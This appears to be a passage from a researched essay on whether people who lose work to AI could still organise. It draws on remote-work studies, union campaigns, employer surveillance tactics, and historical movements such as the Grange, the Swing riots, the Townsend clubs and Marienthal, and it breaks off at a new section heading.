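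Moving 13 miles further out is very different from moving to another state. A suburban family can still reach the main square for an afternoon's march, though the trip is harder, and can keep the same friends, union branch or church. Many of the people who left Detroit moved to its suburbs. The city, often cited as proof that people leave when industry does, shrank from about 1.85 million residents in 1950 to 640,000 in 2020, but its metropolitan area had roughly 4.4 million people in 2020, about as many as in 1970. Racial segregation and new motorways had as much to do with the move to the suburbs as lost jobs did.

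### Two forecasts for cities

One forecast is that AI will remove much of the reason for large cities. The economist Alfred Marshall argued in 1890 that people in the same trade learn from one another when they live close together. A young lawyer in London or programmer in San Francisco can learn a lot from more experienced colleagues, and employers pay high rents partly for this reason. People can now get some of the same knowledge from AI anywhere. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied about 5,000 customer support workers who were given an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, apparently because the assistant passed on the best workers' methods.

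High rents would be hard to justify if both the knowledge and the jobs left. *The Next Great Job Churn Is Already Starting* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) describes research finding that the American metropolitan areas most vulnerable to AI have well-educated residents and high living costs. People there would gain more by leaving than people in a cheap town with the same job losses.

Similar forecasts have been wrong before. Victorian writers thought the railway and the telegraph would make cities obsolete, and people made the same prediction about the internet in the 1990s. Large cities kept growing, partly because cheap transport let firms serve a whole country from one place. People who expect AI to be different point out that a telephone is useful only with a knowledgeable person at the other end. This difference is real but does not apply to all kinds of knowledge. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023)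 examined 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications and found that remote teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs, though few people in any city do research for a living.

*AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics* (Kikuchi, 2025) also claims that AI concentrates work further, and estimates that AI adoption increased the concentration of industry within Tokyo by 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The evidence is weak because firms in central Tokyo were already concentrated and more likely to use AI, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, and because the data end in 2023, when generative AI was new. The study also covers only Tokyo's 23 central wards, so it cannot show whether anyone left the metropolitan area.

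The opposite forecast is that people will stay in cities because they like them. Adler (2026), in *AI May Dramatically Disrupt The American City*, argues that people want to live in vibrant communities with art and culture, and that this gives cities some bargaining power over rich residents who threaten to leave. People also stay for family, hospitals and the chance of meeting a partner. Most retired people could live more cheaply elsewhere but do not move, which supports this view. Houses also remain after the jobs have gone, so if well-paid workers left San Francisco, rents would fall and people who could never afford to live there might move in.

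But much of the money cities spend on services and culture comes from the people and firms that might leave. Research cited by Autor and colleagues found that areas exposed to Chinese imports lost local tax revenue and provided fewer public services. If empty offices had the same effect, a city could lose its jobs first and then its libraries, late buses and clinics. The two forecasts may therefore describe the same city at different times, with people staying for the amenities until the city can no longer pay for them.

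### Staying put with less money

People may also stay because they cannot afford to leave, or because nowhere else is better. In a student essay, Adler imagines a city of underemployed people who live near an empty downtown and run errands for AI systems while the stock market soars. The scenario is not a forecast based on data, but parts of it resemble what happened after the earlier job losses, when many former factory workers in the areas hit by Chinese imports ended up in worse-paid work, or none, in the same place.

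Americans were already moving less before generative AI. Faber and colleagues report that the share of people moving between counties each year fell by 1.9 percentage points from 1992 to 2015. Moving requires a deposit, a van and often a few weeks without pay. Homeowners in a declining city may also be unable to sell their house for enough to buy one elsewhere.

AI could also remove the main reason people moved after earlier slumps. The workers in Blanchard and Katz's study left states with few jobs for states with more. If AI reduced the demand for labour everywhere, an unemployed accountant in Boston would find no more openings in Dallas than at home. Nationwide job losses might therefore cause less migration than local ones, even if many more people lost their jobs. Unemployed people would still have a reason to move to cheaper housing.

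In this outcome, a city's density might hardly change while its residents lost their colleagues, their savings and the means to travel. They could still fill the local square, but sending a thousand people to the capital would be harder if few could pay the fare. They might therefore be able to organise within each city but not between cities.

The design of state payments could determine how many people stay. Suppose everyone in a country receives $1,500 a month. A person who pays $1,200 in rent in a large city has $300 left, but would have $900 left in a town where rent is $600. A uniform payment would therefore give people without work a strong financial reason to leave expensive cities, although many pensioners already face a similar choice and stay. A payment that required people to live in a particular city would encourage them to stay there. Adler reports that New York City is introducing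 a guaranteed income for some young people without secure housing, which would have this effect if recipients lost the money when they moved away.

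## What remote work did to workers' ties and organising

When offices closed in 2020, millions of people kept their jobs but stopped seeing their colleagues in person. This makes remote work the closest thing to a test of how workers organise without a shared workplace.

The pandemic raised home working by as much as almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace, and the increase has lasted. Americans worked about 26 percent of their full paid days at home in July 2026, according to Barrero, Bloom and colleagues' *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (2026). The share varied little from November 2025 to March 2026, staying between 24.5 and 27.3 percent, according to FRED's *Work from Home Rate* (2026), which republishes the SWAA's monthly results.

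In the year to August 2026, however, 62 percent of full-time employees still worked only on site, 26 percent divided their week between home and the workplace, and 12 percent worked only at home. Working from home was more common among people with more education. In 2026, workers with a graduate degree spent 33 percent of their working days at home, against 19 percent for those who had not gone beyond high school. Barrero and colleagues acknowledge that their online survey may include too many people who are comfortable with technology, so the true shares working from home could be lower.

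Hybrid workers can also be in the office on different days. Suppose ten teammates each come in three days a week. If they all choose Tuesday to Thursday, the whole team is together on all three. If each chooses days at random, any two of them will overlap on average a little less than two days a week, and all ten will be in the office on about 0.6 percent of days, or once or twice a year.

### Contact within and between teams

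*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) used records of meetings, calls, emails and messages from more than 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States, before and after the company moved everyone to remote work. The records showed how much people communicated and with whom, but not what they said.

The pandemic also closed schools and caused a lot of stress, which might have changed how people worked even if offices had stayed open. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues compared people who were sent home with similar people among the 18 percent of staff who already worked remotely. Both groups lived through the pandemic, but only the first changed where it worked. If those already remote had cut some activity by 5 percent and those sent home had cut it by 15 percent, the move home would account for the 10-point difference.

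Remote work reduced the time people spent collaborating with other groups by about 25 percent, and people added new contacts more slowly. Within their own groups, they communicated more and formed more connections. The records would not have included a chat by the coffee machine, so people may have lost more contact with other groups than the figure shows.

A tighter circle can help start a campaign, as in Chwe's example of the three mutual friends, but most campaigns need more people than one team contains. An American union normally has to show that 30 percent of the workers it wants to represent support an election, and then win a majority of the votes. In a company of 200 people divided into teams of ten, 30 percent is 60 people, the equivalent of six whole teams.

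Knowing one person in each team may not be enough if joining a union is a complex contagion, meaning that people join only after several of their contacts have. Suppose an accountant will sign a union card only after two people she knows in sales have signed. If she knows eight people there, she can lose touch with a quarter of them and still sign, but if she knows only two, losing touch with either means she never will. A moderate fall in average contact could therefore cut some teams off completely and make no difference to others. Yang and colleagues did not measure organising, so their study cannot show how often this happens.

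Short distances can also reduce contact. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues must comment on an engineer's code before the company uses it. Before the offices closed, some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. Engineers who sat with their whole team received about 1.9 more comments on each program than those on split teams. Once everyone worked from home, that advantage shrank by about 1.5 comments. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that sitting near teammates raises feedback by 18.3 percent.

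Working a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback between colleagues as much as working several states apart. Most teams moved a meeting online if even one member could not attend in person, so a single distant colleague affected the whole team. When a team that sat together hired someone who worked elsewhere, the original members gave each other much less feedback, although they still sat side by side. Hiring someone in the same building had no such effect.

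Asking for help is one of the ordinary ways colleagues get to know each other, so a drop in feedback on code may weaken their ties. People who stop correcting each other's work may still show solidarity in other ways, such as complaining about the boss together. Young and recently hired engineers, who probably had the fewest ties to begin with, lost the most feedback.

Remote work may also keep young people out of such workplaces. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. The pattern began before generative AI spread and remains after they control for each occupation's exposure to it, which suggests that AI does not explain all of the fall in openings for young office workers.

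### Organising from home

For *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), Kapoor, Sun and colleagues interviewed 29 people who had organised unions, petitions or other joint action at 17 American workplaces, most of them technology companies. All 29 had organised remotely at some point.

Remote work helped organisers reach colleagues in other cities and talk without being overheard at the next desk. Many companies held video calls to help staff get acquainted, which made it normal to contact a stranger. An organiser could use the company's messaging system to send a vague invitation to chat, then move the conversation to a private app.

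In nearly every interview, people said trust was harder to build online. One pointed out that after talking to someone in an office you will see them around again, whereas after a video call you have to arrange another one. Organisers often began with colleagues they had got to know before going remote. Someone hired during the pandemic would have had no such colleagues.

The interviews also provide some direct evidence of thresholds. Many workers would openly support a campaign only after a certain percentage of their colleagues had backed it, and people with more to lose were more cautious. Some groups therefore collected pledges in private and went public once they had enough. Supporters also changed their profile pictures or used matching backgrounds on video calls, so everyone in a meeting could see how many people supported the campaign.

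Reiber, Chator and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they interviewed 17 members of six American unions in early 2025 for *Organizing in the Digital Age*. At one mostly remote technology company, union organisers approached colleagues through Slack, a workplace messaging service. One worker they approached said it felt "kind of icky" because they went straight to strategy without forming a human connection first. Another organiser at the company tried inviting colleagues to play a video game.

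Group chats worked better for spreading news than for settling disagreements. People in a meeting have to let each other finish, but in a chat everyone can post an opinion without reading anyone else's. One worker could miss a hundred messages in an hour. At a food and entertainment business, arguments about a strike became so bitter that all the members Reiber and colleagues interviewed had left the main online group. Yet chats connected kitchen workers there with customer-facing staff they had hardly met.

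The mostly remote company also had the clearest success. Organisers used the union's Slack to publicise ways management had broken their contract, and three times as many people joined the organising discussions. They then posted a complaint on the company's own Slack, where colleagues added supportive emojis until the message reached the software's limit. Anyone at the company could see the emojis and knew that others could too, which is close to the common knowledge that a crowd creates. But adding an emoji is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a day's pay, so it is weaker evidence of who would strike.

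The two sets of interviews cannot show whether remote workers organise less than other workers. They covered only people already involved in a union or campaign, so they missed workplaces where none ever started. They also did not compare similar workplaces with and without a shared office.

### Employers that watch organisers

Online conversations leave records that an employer may be able to read. In nearly all of Kapoor and colleagues' interviews, organisers said management had retaliated against them or fellow organisers through dismissals, poor performance reviews or cancelled projects. A few suspected or knew that their employer had installed tracking software after the pandemic began. Workers at the mostly remote company told Reiber and colleagues that people had lost their jobs over posts in the union's own Slack. These are the workers' accounts, and neither study interviewed the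 employers.

Unions usually advise organisers to stay off company devices and software. This is hard for remote workers, who rarely have all their colleagues' personal phone numbers, so the first message often has to go through the employer's system. In an office they could have walked over to somebody's desk.

Nearly all the organisers Kapoor and colleagues interviewed were burnt out or knew other organisers who were. They organised on top of their jobs, and had to calm quarrels among colleagues as well as deal with managers. Some also received messages about the dispute at all hours, in company channels they could not mute.

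Employers also use technology against unions where people work on site. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and identifies the four tactics in its title.

| Tactic | Example | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Amazon ranked Whole Foods shops by their risk of unionising, using data such as staff turnover | Coordination |
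| Spacing | Employers used scheduling software to move union supporters to other shops | Coordination |
| Screaming | Amazon sent anti-union messages through the app that its staff needed for work | Coordination |
| Scabbing | Amazon rerouted orders away from strikers | Leverage |

Some employers deliberately space workers apart, sometimes by keeping them at isolated stations within one building, apparently because they believe that nearness helps workers organise. Remote work unintentionally has some of the same effect.

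Digital work can also make strikers easier to replace because, unlike most factory strikers, they may leave behind a copy of their work that someone else can continue. When graduate workers at Boston University went on strike in 2024, the university could still use the course materials they had left in its online teaching system. A dean also suggested using generative AI to give students feedback.

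Reiber, Kim and colleagues chose these campaigns because technology had played a large part in them, and deliberately left out the employers' explanations. One co-author also helped organise at Boston University. Their review is therefore better evidence that employers use these tactics than of how common or effective the tactics are. In *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), the American privacy organisation EPIC calls such methods "algorithmic unionbusting" and notes that they can be hard to pin down.

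### Union membership, voting and protest

*Hybrid Working and Union Membership* (Theodossiou and Zangelidis, 2023) comes closest to a causal estimate, using repeated interviews with the same British households from 2010 to early 2020. It found that union membership fell when a workplace offered home working, even among employees who didn't use it. Unions had more trouble both recruiting members and keeping them.

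The effect on people who stayed in the office resembles what Emanuel and colleagues found when a team gained one distant member. Theodossiou and Zangelidis think home working may weaken the norm of joining a union. People may also feel less of the social pressure Olson described when their colleagues are not around. Vandaele and Piasna (2023) also expected remote work to weaken the norm of union membership, and saw online communities of workers as a possible place to organise.

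The British result is not proof, because home working was not assigned at random, and employers that introduced it may also have been hiring more contractors or opening new departments where unions had never had members. The data also end before the pandemic, which made home working much more common. American official statistics do not settle the matter, because annual union membership figures do not separate remote workers from others, and published union election results do not show how many voters worked at home.

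There appears to be no causal study of whether remote work changes how much people vote, volunteer or protest. It could increase all three by freeing up commuting time. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam reported that each extra ten minutes of daily commuting was associated with about 10 percent less involvement in community affairs. But while people who no longer commute may have more time for a tenants' meeting, they may also have lost touch with colleagues who would have invited them.

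Researchers could test by experiment whether remote work affects organising. At the Chinese travel company Trip.com, Bloom, Han and Liang used employees' birthdays to decide who could work at home two days a week, which made the choice as good as random. Resignations fell by a third among those allowed to do so. The researchers measured performance and resignations rather than political activity, but a similar experiment in a country with independent unions could include questions about joining a union or going to a protest.

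### Campaigns against returning to the office

People have also organised around remote work itself. The Irish union Fórsa, in *Vote Yes to Protect Remote Work*, asked members for their votes, told them that 68 percent of members had saved money through remote and hybrid work, and invited non-members to join. Fórsa also uses its own commissioned research to argue against compulsory returns to the office. Because it is a campaigning organisation, its figures are better evidence of how it recruits than of the effects of remote work.

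In April 2023, more than 150,000 Canadian federal workers went on strike over pay and remote work. Many had worked at home for most of the previous three years. Within about two weeks they won higher pay, but on remote work they got only a side letter that left decisions to managers. The next year the government told staff to come in at least three days a week.

Amazon's office staff had no union when the company ordered them to work on site three days a week in 2023. Tens of thousands joined an internal Slack channel to oppose the order, and some of them walked out in Seattle that May. Amazon counted about 300 people at the walkout, while the organisers counted more. The company kept the policy and later extended it to five days.

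Amazon employees found each other easily, but few who joined the channel were prepared to walk out. The Canadians did strike, and they had a union, a strike fund and bargaining rights from long before the pandemic. Their experience shows that people who work at home can strike when such an organisation already exists, but not that they could have built one from home.

Remote work can divide a workforce. A warehouse worker gains nothing directly from a software engineer's right to work from home, and may resent it. A union that represents both would need to find a demand they share, such as pay.

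### Workers who never shared a workplace

Some remote workers have never shared a workplace with colleagues. In *Workers of the Internet Unite?*, Wood, Lehdonvirta and Graham (2018) used 107 interviews and a survey of 658 freelancers to study people in six Asian and African countries who did jobs such as writing and programming for clients they found through online platforms. Many belonged to social media groups where they exchanged advice and support and warned each other about bad clients. But the groups were divided by nationality, occupation and platform, and unions were absent. The freelancers also competed with one another for jobs and had no single employer to bargain with.

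On Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website, employers post small tasks, such as labelling a photograph, often for a few cents each. *We Are Dynamo* (Salehi, Irani and colleagues, 2015) describes a year of fieldwork among the workers and a website, Dynamo, that the researchers built to help the workers run campaigns.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk feared that the company would close their accounts if it learned who was organising, but a site open to everyone could fill up with outsiders. Salehi and colleagues therefore posted a task on Mechanical Turk that gave each worker a code for joining their site, Dynamo, so that members could prove they were workers without giving their names.

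Members proposed ideas and voted on them, so they could see how many others cared about the same problem. This started campaigns, but many stalled because people agreed that something should be done and waited for somebody else to do it, or because arguments about details drove them away. Olson's free-rider problem remained after people agreed in a chat room, because somebody still had to spend hours drafting a document.

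A few people, including the researchers, restarted campaigns by doing the tedious work themselves. They summarised a debate, set a deadline for ending it and acted on the result. They changed drafts without waiting for everyone's permission, on the understanding that others could reverse the changes. They also pointed to progress to keep up hope. Members eventually produced guidelines on how academic researchers should treat and pay them, and wrote letters asking Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, to recognise them as human beings.

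Better coordination gave the workers little leverage. Researchers could ignore the guidelines, and if 500 workers had refused a badly paid task, others could have completed it from anywhere. Amazon later closed the account that issued the joining codes, which made it harder for Dynamo to recruit.

The three gig-platform workers in Kapoor and colleagues' study had similar difficulties. Workers came and went so quickly that campaigns kept losing people who remembered what they had already tried. One organiser reported that the platform had deactivated every member of the core organising committee. In theory, American labour law protects employees from such retaliation, but it does not protect independent contractors.

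### What remote workers still have

Remote employees are in a much stronger position than people who lost their jobs to AI would be. They are still paid, so they can afford union dues and perhaps a week on strike. They share an employer, which gives them common grievances, a staff directory and somebody to negotiate with. Above all, they can stop working, as the Canadian civil servants did. Evidence from remote work therefore probably overstates how well people without jobs could organise, and it is almost no help in judging the leverage they would have.

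It may be too pessimistic in other ways. An employer cannot dismiss people it does not employ, and has less opportunity to monitor them. People without jobs would also have more time to campaign than the technology organisers, who had to fit it around full-time work.

The evidence also comes from early in the shift to remote work. Yang and colleagues compared the same office workers before and a few months after they went home, and many of the organisers whom Kapoor and colleagues interviewed in late 2021 could still call on friends from the office. Those friendships will fade as people change jobs. A company that has hired everyone remotely since 2020 would be a harder test, because its staff may never have shared a workplace where they could make friends.

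## How farmers, pensioners and the unemployed organised

Farmers, pensioners and unemployed people have had to organise without the staff directory that remote employees can use to find one another, and many of them also lived far apart. Some of their movements still grew to hundreds of thousands of members, which raises the question of what they used in place of a shared workplace or a crowded street.

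### Lodges and travelling lecturers

The standard American homestead of 160 acres was a square half a mile across, so twenty families filled five square miles. The Grange, an association of farmers founded in 1867, gave such families a local lodge with regular meetings, suppers, debates and secret rituals, and admitted women as full members. By 1875 it had more than 850,000 members in some 20,000 lodges, or about 40 in each. Several Midwestern states passed "Granger laws" that limited what railways and grain warehouses could charge, though these laws were not due to farmers alone, because merchants also wanted cheaper freight. Many of the Grange's co-operative businesses then failed, and by 1880 it had lost most of its members.

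The Farmers' Alliance began in Texas in the late 1870s. In the 1880s it sent lecturers from county to county to explain its co-operatives, found new local alliances and train more lecturers. Many organisers earned fees for the groups they set up. Hundreds of sympathetic newspapers printed the same arguments between visits. By 1890 the Alliance had more than a million members.

Southern farmers had trouble turning these numbers into bargaining power. Under the crop-lien system, merchants lent them seed and food against the coming harvest, so they could not hold back their cotton until the price rose. But they could boycott goods. When makers of jute bagging, the cloth around cotton bales, combined to raise its price in 1888, Alliance members wrapped their bales in cotton cloth instead, and the manufacturers eventually gave way. Anyone at the market could see which farmers had kept to the boycott.

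In *Movements and Parties*, Tarrow follows the farmers from co-operatives into electoral politics. Their People's Party won 8.5 percent of the presidential vote in 1892 and carried four western states because its voters were concentrated there. In 1896 the party backed the Democratic candidate, who lost, and it soon collapsed.

Black farmers, whom the Southern Alliance excluded, formed the Colored Farmers' Alliance. In 1891 its leader called a strike of cotton pickers across the South. Few joined, and in Lee County, Arkansas, a posse hunted down and killed about fifteen people connected with the strike. The pickers could withhold vital work at harvest time, but they had little protection against employers and sheriffs who could deal with each district separately.

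### How far unrest travelled in 1830

English farm labourers had no national organisation when they began breaking threshing machines, burning barns and demanding higher wages in 1830. Some of them signed threatening letters "Captain Swing", after a fictional leader. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) traces how the unrest spread among England's 10,335 parishes, using records of 2,818 incidents over 40 weeks.

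Aidt and colleagues found that a riot within 10 kilometres of a parish, about as far as most labourers usually travelled, raised the number of riots expected there the following week by more than half the average. Equal poverty alone might have led neighbouring parishes to riot at about the same time. A parish's poverty changed little from week to week, so the researchers compared each parish with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected the whole country.

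An average parish had 34 others within that distance. In the middle weeks of the unrest, one riot could lead to about 1.7 more in the surrounding parishes a week later, so the unrest grew like an epidemic. This figure assumes that the surrounding parishes had no other riot near them already, so it describes the edge of the unrest better than its centre. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021) found in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* that this spread more than tripled the direct effect of local conditions such as economic hardship.

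Fairs helped the riots spread. Parishes near a fair had more riots the week after it, mainly if there had already been riots close to the fairground. This suggests that people took the news home. Unrest also spread more readily to parishes that had sent petitions to Parliament, a sign that local activists lived there. Being near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no clear difference. Arrests reduced rioting in the parish where they took place but not in neighbouring parishes.

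Aidt and colleagues conclude that the unrest spread through personal networks, but they inferred these networks from distance and had no record of who knew whom. The place where a newspaper was printed also doesn't show who read it or heard it read aloud. Small incidents, such as arson and threatening letters, spread about twice as readily as large ones. One person can set fire to a haystack, so the spread of arson is weaker evidence of people's ability to act together than the spread of wage protests.

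The rioters won some local concessions before a new government arrested about 2,000 people within a month. The authorities hanged 19 and transported nearly 500 to Australia. In a 2017 version of the study, Aidt and colleagues write that the riots contributed to the Great Reform Act of 1832. If they are right, fear of the labourers helped persuade Parliament to extend the vote, though to people richer than the labourers.

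### Railways and Swedish popular movements

Transport mattered much more in Sweden, where temperance societies, free churches, trade unions and left-wing parties had 700,000 members by 1910, in a population of 5.5 million. *Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation* (Melander, 2020) traced their growth in 2,277 municipalities from 1881 to 1910, a period when the railway network more than doubled in length.

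Places with railways might have had more movements anyway, for instance because they were growing faster. Melander therefore used two abandoned national railway plans from the 1840s and 1850s that still influenced where later lines went. A municipality that happened to lie between two big cities on the planners' maps was more likely to get a railway, whatever its politics. Municipalities that ended up closer to a railway for this reason were more likely to have a movement, and their movements had more members and more organisations.

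The share of municipalities with at least one movement rose from 12 to 76 percent over the period. Melander's estimates imply that better access to railways accounted for about 7 percentage points of this 64-point rise, and that most of it had other causes.

The movements grew where more passengers arrived, but not where more freight did. This suggests that the trains helped the movements by carrying people, such as travelling preachers and agitators, and not just by bringing trade. Telegraph lines and the post did not explain the result either. In Denmark, *Tracks to Modernity* (2025) found that parishes with railways were also more likely to have assembly houses and folk high schools, where people met to discuss politics.

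The Swedish and English results conflict less than they appear to. Aidt and colleagues suggest that transport may matter less when unrest spreads quickly and without central direction. Farm labourers also had little reason to ride in coaches, whereas a union could send a speaker by train. Founding a union branch took someone with some knowledge and a few free evenings, while a labourer could hear of a riot from a neighbour and start another the next night.

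### From Punjab to the edge of Delhi

In September 2020, India's parliament passed three laws that loosened the rules on selling crops. Many farmers, especially in Punjab and Haryana, feared that the government would stop buying grain at guaranteed prices and leave them to bargain with large companies. They blocked railway lines in Punjab, which stopped goods trains for weeks, but the government kept the laws. In November, tens of thousands of farmers drove to Delhi in tractors and trailers. When police stopped them at the city's borders, they camped on the main roads for more than a year.

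The Indian farmers' villages kept the protest camps going. Families took turns at the protest while neighbours looked after their fields, and Sikh temples and volunteers ran free kitchens. In early 2021 the council of Virk Khurd, a village in Punjab, told each household to send someone for a week or pay a fine of 1,500 rupees. The fine was a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, and it relied on villagers knowing who had stayed at home. The farmers also had unions with years of practice, unlike France's yellow vests, who first found one another online. About 40 of these unions formed a coalition to negotiate.

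Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in November 2021 that the government would repeal the laws. Elections were a few months away in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh, where farmers make up a large part of the electorate, though Modi did not give this as the reason. The farmers did not get the legal guarantee of minimum prices that they had also demanded.

These farmers organised while living in thousands of villages, but they put pressure on the government by gathering in one place. Because they were dispersed, they needed vehicles, food and months of spare labour to act together. A scattered population without savings or land might not be able to do this.

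### Pensioners with votes

Pensioners cannot strike. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, proposed that the government pay $150 a month to every American over 60 who agreed to spend the money within the month. The version that reached Congress offered $200 and required recipients to give up paid work. Supporters began forming clubs, and by the end of 1934 there were about 1,000, mostly in California and the West, according to Brownlee's review of the sociologist Edwin Amenta's book on the movement. UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Townsend Plan* (2024) puts the eventual total at 8,000 clubs and 2 million members, an average of 250 people per club, which is few enough to meet in a church hall.

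The historian Linda Gordon writes in History News Network's *Creating the “Senior Citizen” Political Identity* that Townsend's business partner, Robert Clements, built the organisation with some 300 recruiters. The recruiters received no wages but kept about a fifth of the 12 cents each new member paid. Many had worked for the Anti-Saloon League, a campaign against alcohol, so they knew how to start local groups. A two-cent newsletter kept the clubs in touch.

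Paying recruiters by commission helps with the problem that defeated Olson's farmers, because recruiters gain from their own effort even if the campaign achieves nothing. It also invites abuse, and critics accused the movement's leaders of corruption. Nearly all the members were white Protestants, and there were few clubs in the South, where many white people objected to a pension that would also go to Black people.

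Congress never adopted the plan, which opponents calculated would transfer half the national income to one-eleventh of the population. But the movement seems to have raised the pensions that older people did get. *Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky, 2005) compared American states in the 1930s and 1940s and found that the movement directly influenced both Old Age Assistance, a joint federal and state programme, and a 1939 Senate vote on more generous pensions, even after accounting for public opinion. Its influence depended on the political situation in each state. Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act of 1935* describes Old Age Assistance as the main form of old-age support until the 1950s.

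The Townsend clubs are a hopeful precedent for people who might one day live on state payments. Their members could offer politicians votes and threaten to withdraw them, and more than 100 members of Congress joined a caucus that supported the clubs. But the members' younger relatives still worked and paid taxes, so the government did not depend on pensioners alone for its legitimacy or its income.

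### The unemployed at the relief office

In American cities in the early 1930s, the unemployed met in breadlines, at employment offices and at relief offices, although Olson remarked that they do not naturally gather as workers do. Communist organisers had instructions to form groups by factory, but Rosenzweig's *Organizing the Unemployed* describes how most of the resulting Unemployed Councils formed around neighbourhoods.

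Some of the councils' meeting halls brought jobless men together, as the workplace once had. Piven and Cloward, in *The unemployed workers’ movement*, a chapter of their 1977 book *Poor People's Movements*, quote an account of halls in Chicago where these men came to rest and talk. When someone brought news of an eviction a few blocks away, the men would march there, gathering others as they went, and carry the family's furniture back inside. Nobody planned these actions in advance, so the police could not stop them before they began. Density helped, because a crowd that took two hours to assemble would have found the house already empty.

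The unemployed could not strike, but they could disrupt relief offices. They arrived in large groups without appointments and refused to leave until officials helped them. When Chicago halved its relief payments in 1932, 25,000 people marched through the centre, and the city borrowed money to restore the payments. Atlanta dropped a plan to remove 23,000 families from relief after a thousand people rallied at the courthouse. Mayors who could not pay pressed the federal government for money. Chicago's mayor told a congressional committee in June 1932 that if Washington did not send $150 million at once, it should be ready to send troops later.

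Piven and Cloward credit disruption with winning much of this relief. But spending would probably have risen anyway as more people lost their jobs. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine *Dissent*, points out that many of the cities that paid the most relief, such as Rochester and Buffalo, do not appear in Piven and Cloward's account of the protests. Showing how much protest achieved would require comparing cities with similar unemployment but different amounts of protest.

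The councils also had trouble keeping members. Rosenzweig estimates that the movement had perhaps 100,000 active members in 1933, less than 1 percent of the unemployed. People left when they found work, and the most capable organisers tended to find it first. If AI caused permanent unemployment, movements would lose fewer leaders to new jobs, though they might also lose the people who joined because they expected their lives to improve.

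Unemployed people organised outside the big cities too. Followers of A. J. Muste, a minister turned labour organiser, set up Unemployed Leagues in small industrial and mining towns in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The leagues used patriotic symbols instead of revolutionary slogans, and worked with self-help groups that exchanged labour for food and fuel. These exchanges gave people a reason to stay involved between protests.

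### Marienthal

Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, had nearly all the advantages for organising that living close together is supposed to provide. Most families had depended on one textile factory, and the village had a library, a theatre group, sports clubs and a strong Social Democratic party. The factory closed over 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village with a team in 1931 and 1932, and published *Marienthal* in 1933.

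Most people stayed and still lived close together, but they took less part in public life. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60 percent, despite a reduced rate for the unemployed, and most clubs lost members. The men did little with all their free time. When the researchers timed people on the main street, men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. Some people used what they knew about their neighbours against them. Anonymous reports accusing neighbours of doing odd jobs while drawing benefits became more common, and most proved unfounded.

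Losing their work may have taken away the will of Marienthal's residents to act, even though they lived close together, but they also had nobody nearby to put pressure on. The factory was gone, and the national government set the rules on benefits. In Chicago, by contrast, a crowd could walk to an office where an official had the power to hand out food that afternoon. Marienthal was also only one village. Benefits there were very low and had already run out for some families, so poverty may have done as much harm as idleness.

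The difference from the United States is also smaller than it first appears. If fewer than 1 in 100 unemployed Americans were active in the movement, most of the country's unemployed behaved more like the people of Marienthal than like the crowds outside the relief offices. Piven and Cloward write that most people who lost their jobs suffered quietly, especially at first, and blamed themselves.

### Meetings, organisers, transport and pressure

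| Group | Local meetings | Organisers | Travel and communication | Means of pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grange and Farmers' Alliance | Lodges | Lecturers, some paid | Roads, railways, newspapers | Votes, boycotts | State laws, a short-lived party |
| Captain Swing rioters | Villages and fairs | Local activists | Word of mouth | Riot and arson, no vote | Some concessions, then repression |
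| Swedish movements | Local branches | Travelling agitators and preachers | Railways | Strikes, few votes at first | Large membership, wider suffrage |
| Indian farmers | Village councils and unions | Experienced union leaders | Tractors, phones | Votes, blocked roads | Repeal of three laws |
| Townsend clubs | Clubs | About 300, on commission | Newsletter | Votes | Plan rejected, better pensions |
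| Unemployed Americans | Neighbourhood councils | Party activists | Mostly on foot | Disruption, votes | More relief, fewer evictions |
| Marienthal | Clubs, which shrank | No new ones | Lived close together | Votes | Withdrawal |

The movements that won something all met in person in small local groups, and all had some way to pressure people in power. Newspapers and railways connected the local groups but did not replace them. Paid organisers were common but not essential, since the Swing rioters spread unrest across much of England without any. Travel mattered most when a movement had to found branches in new places or bring members to a distant capital.

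Seven cases cannot establish a rule, especially because historians mostly write about movements that grew large. If 200 scattered groups held local meetings and only ten became famous, someone who studied those ten would find local meetings in every one. They might conclude that meetings explained the groups' success, although 95 percent of the groups that held them had failed.

The Swing and Swedish studies partly avoid this problem because they include parishes that never rioted and municipalities that never had a movement. They can show why unrest or organisation reached one place and not another, but not why England had a wave of riots in 1830 when other poor countries did not. Researchers chose Marienthal because almost the whole village was out of work, not because its residents had attracted attention, so its experience may be closer to what usually happens when a town loses its employer.

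## What online coordination achieves across many places

The Farmers' Alliance sent out lecturers for about a decade before it had a million members. In 2018 an online petition against French fuel taxes collected a million signatures in about six months. Joining the Alliance took more commitment, because members went to meetings, while signing a petition takes a minute.

Turnout, the survival of the organisation and political change need separate evidence, because a movement can bring people onto the streets and then collapse, and a movement that collapses can still get what it asked for. Researchers know most about turnout because they can count protests in many places and compare them.

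### The home towns of Pavel Durov's fellow students

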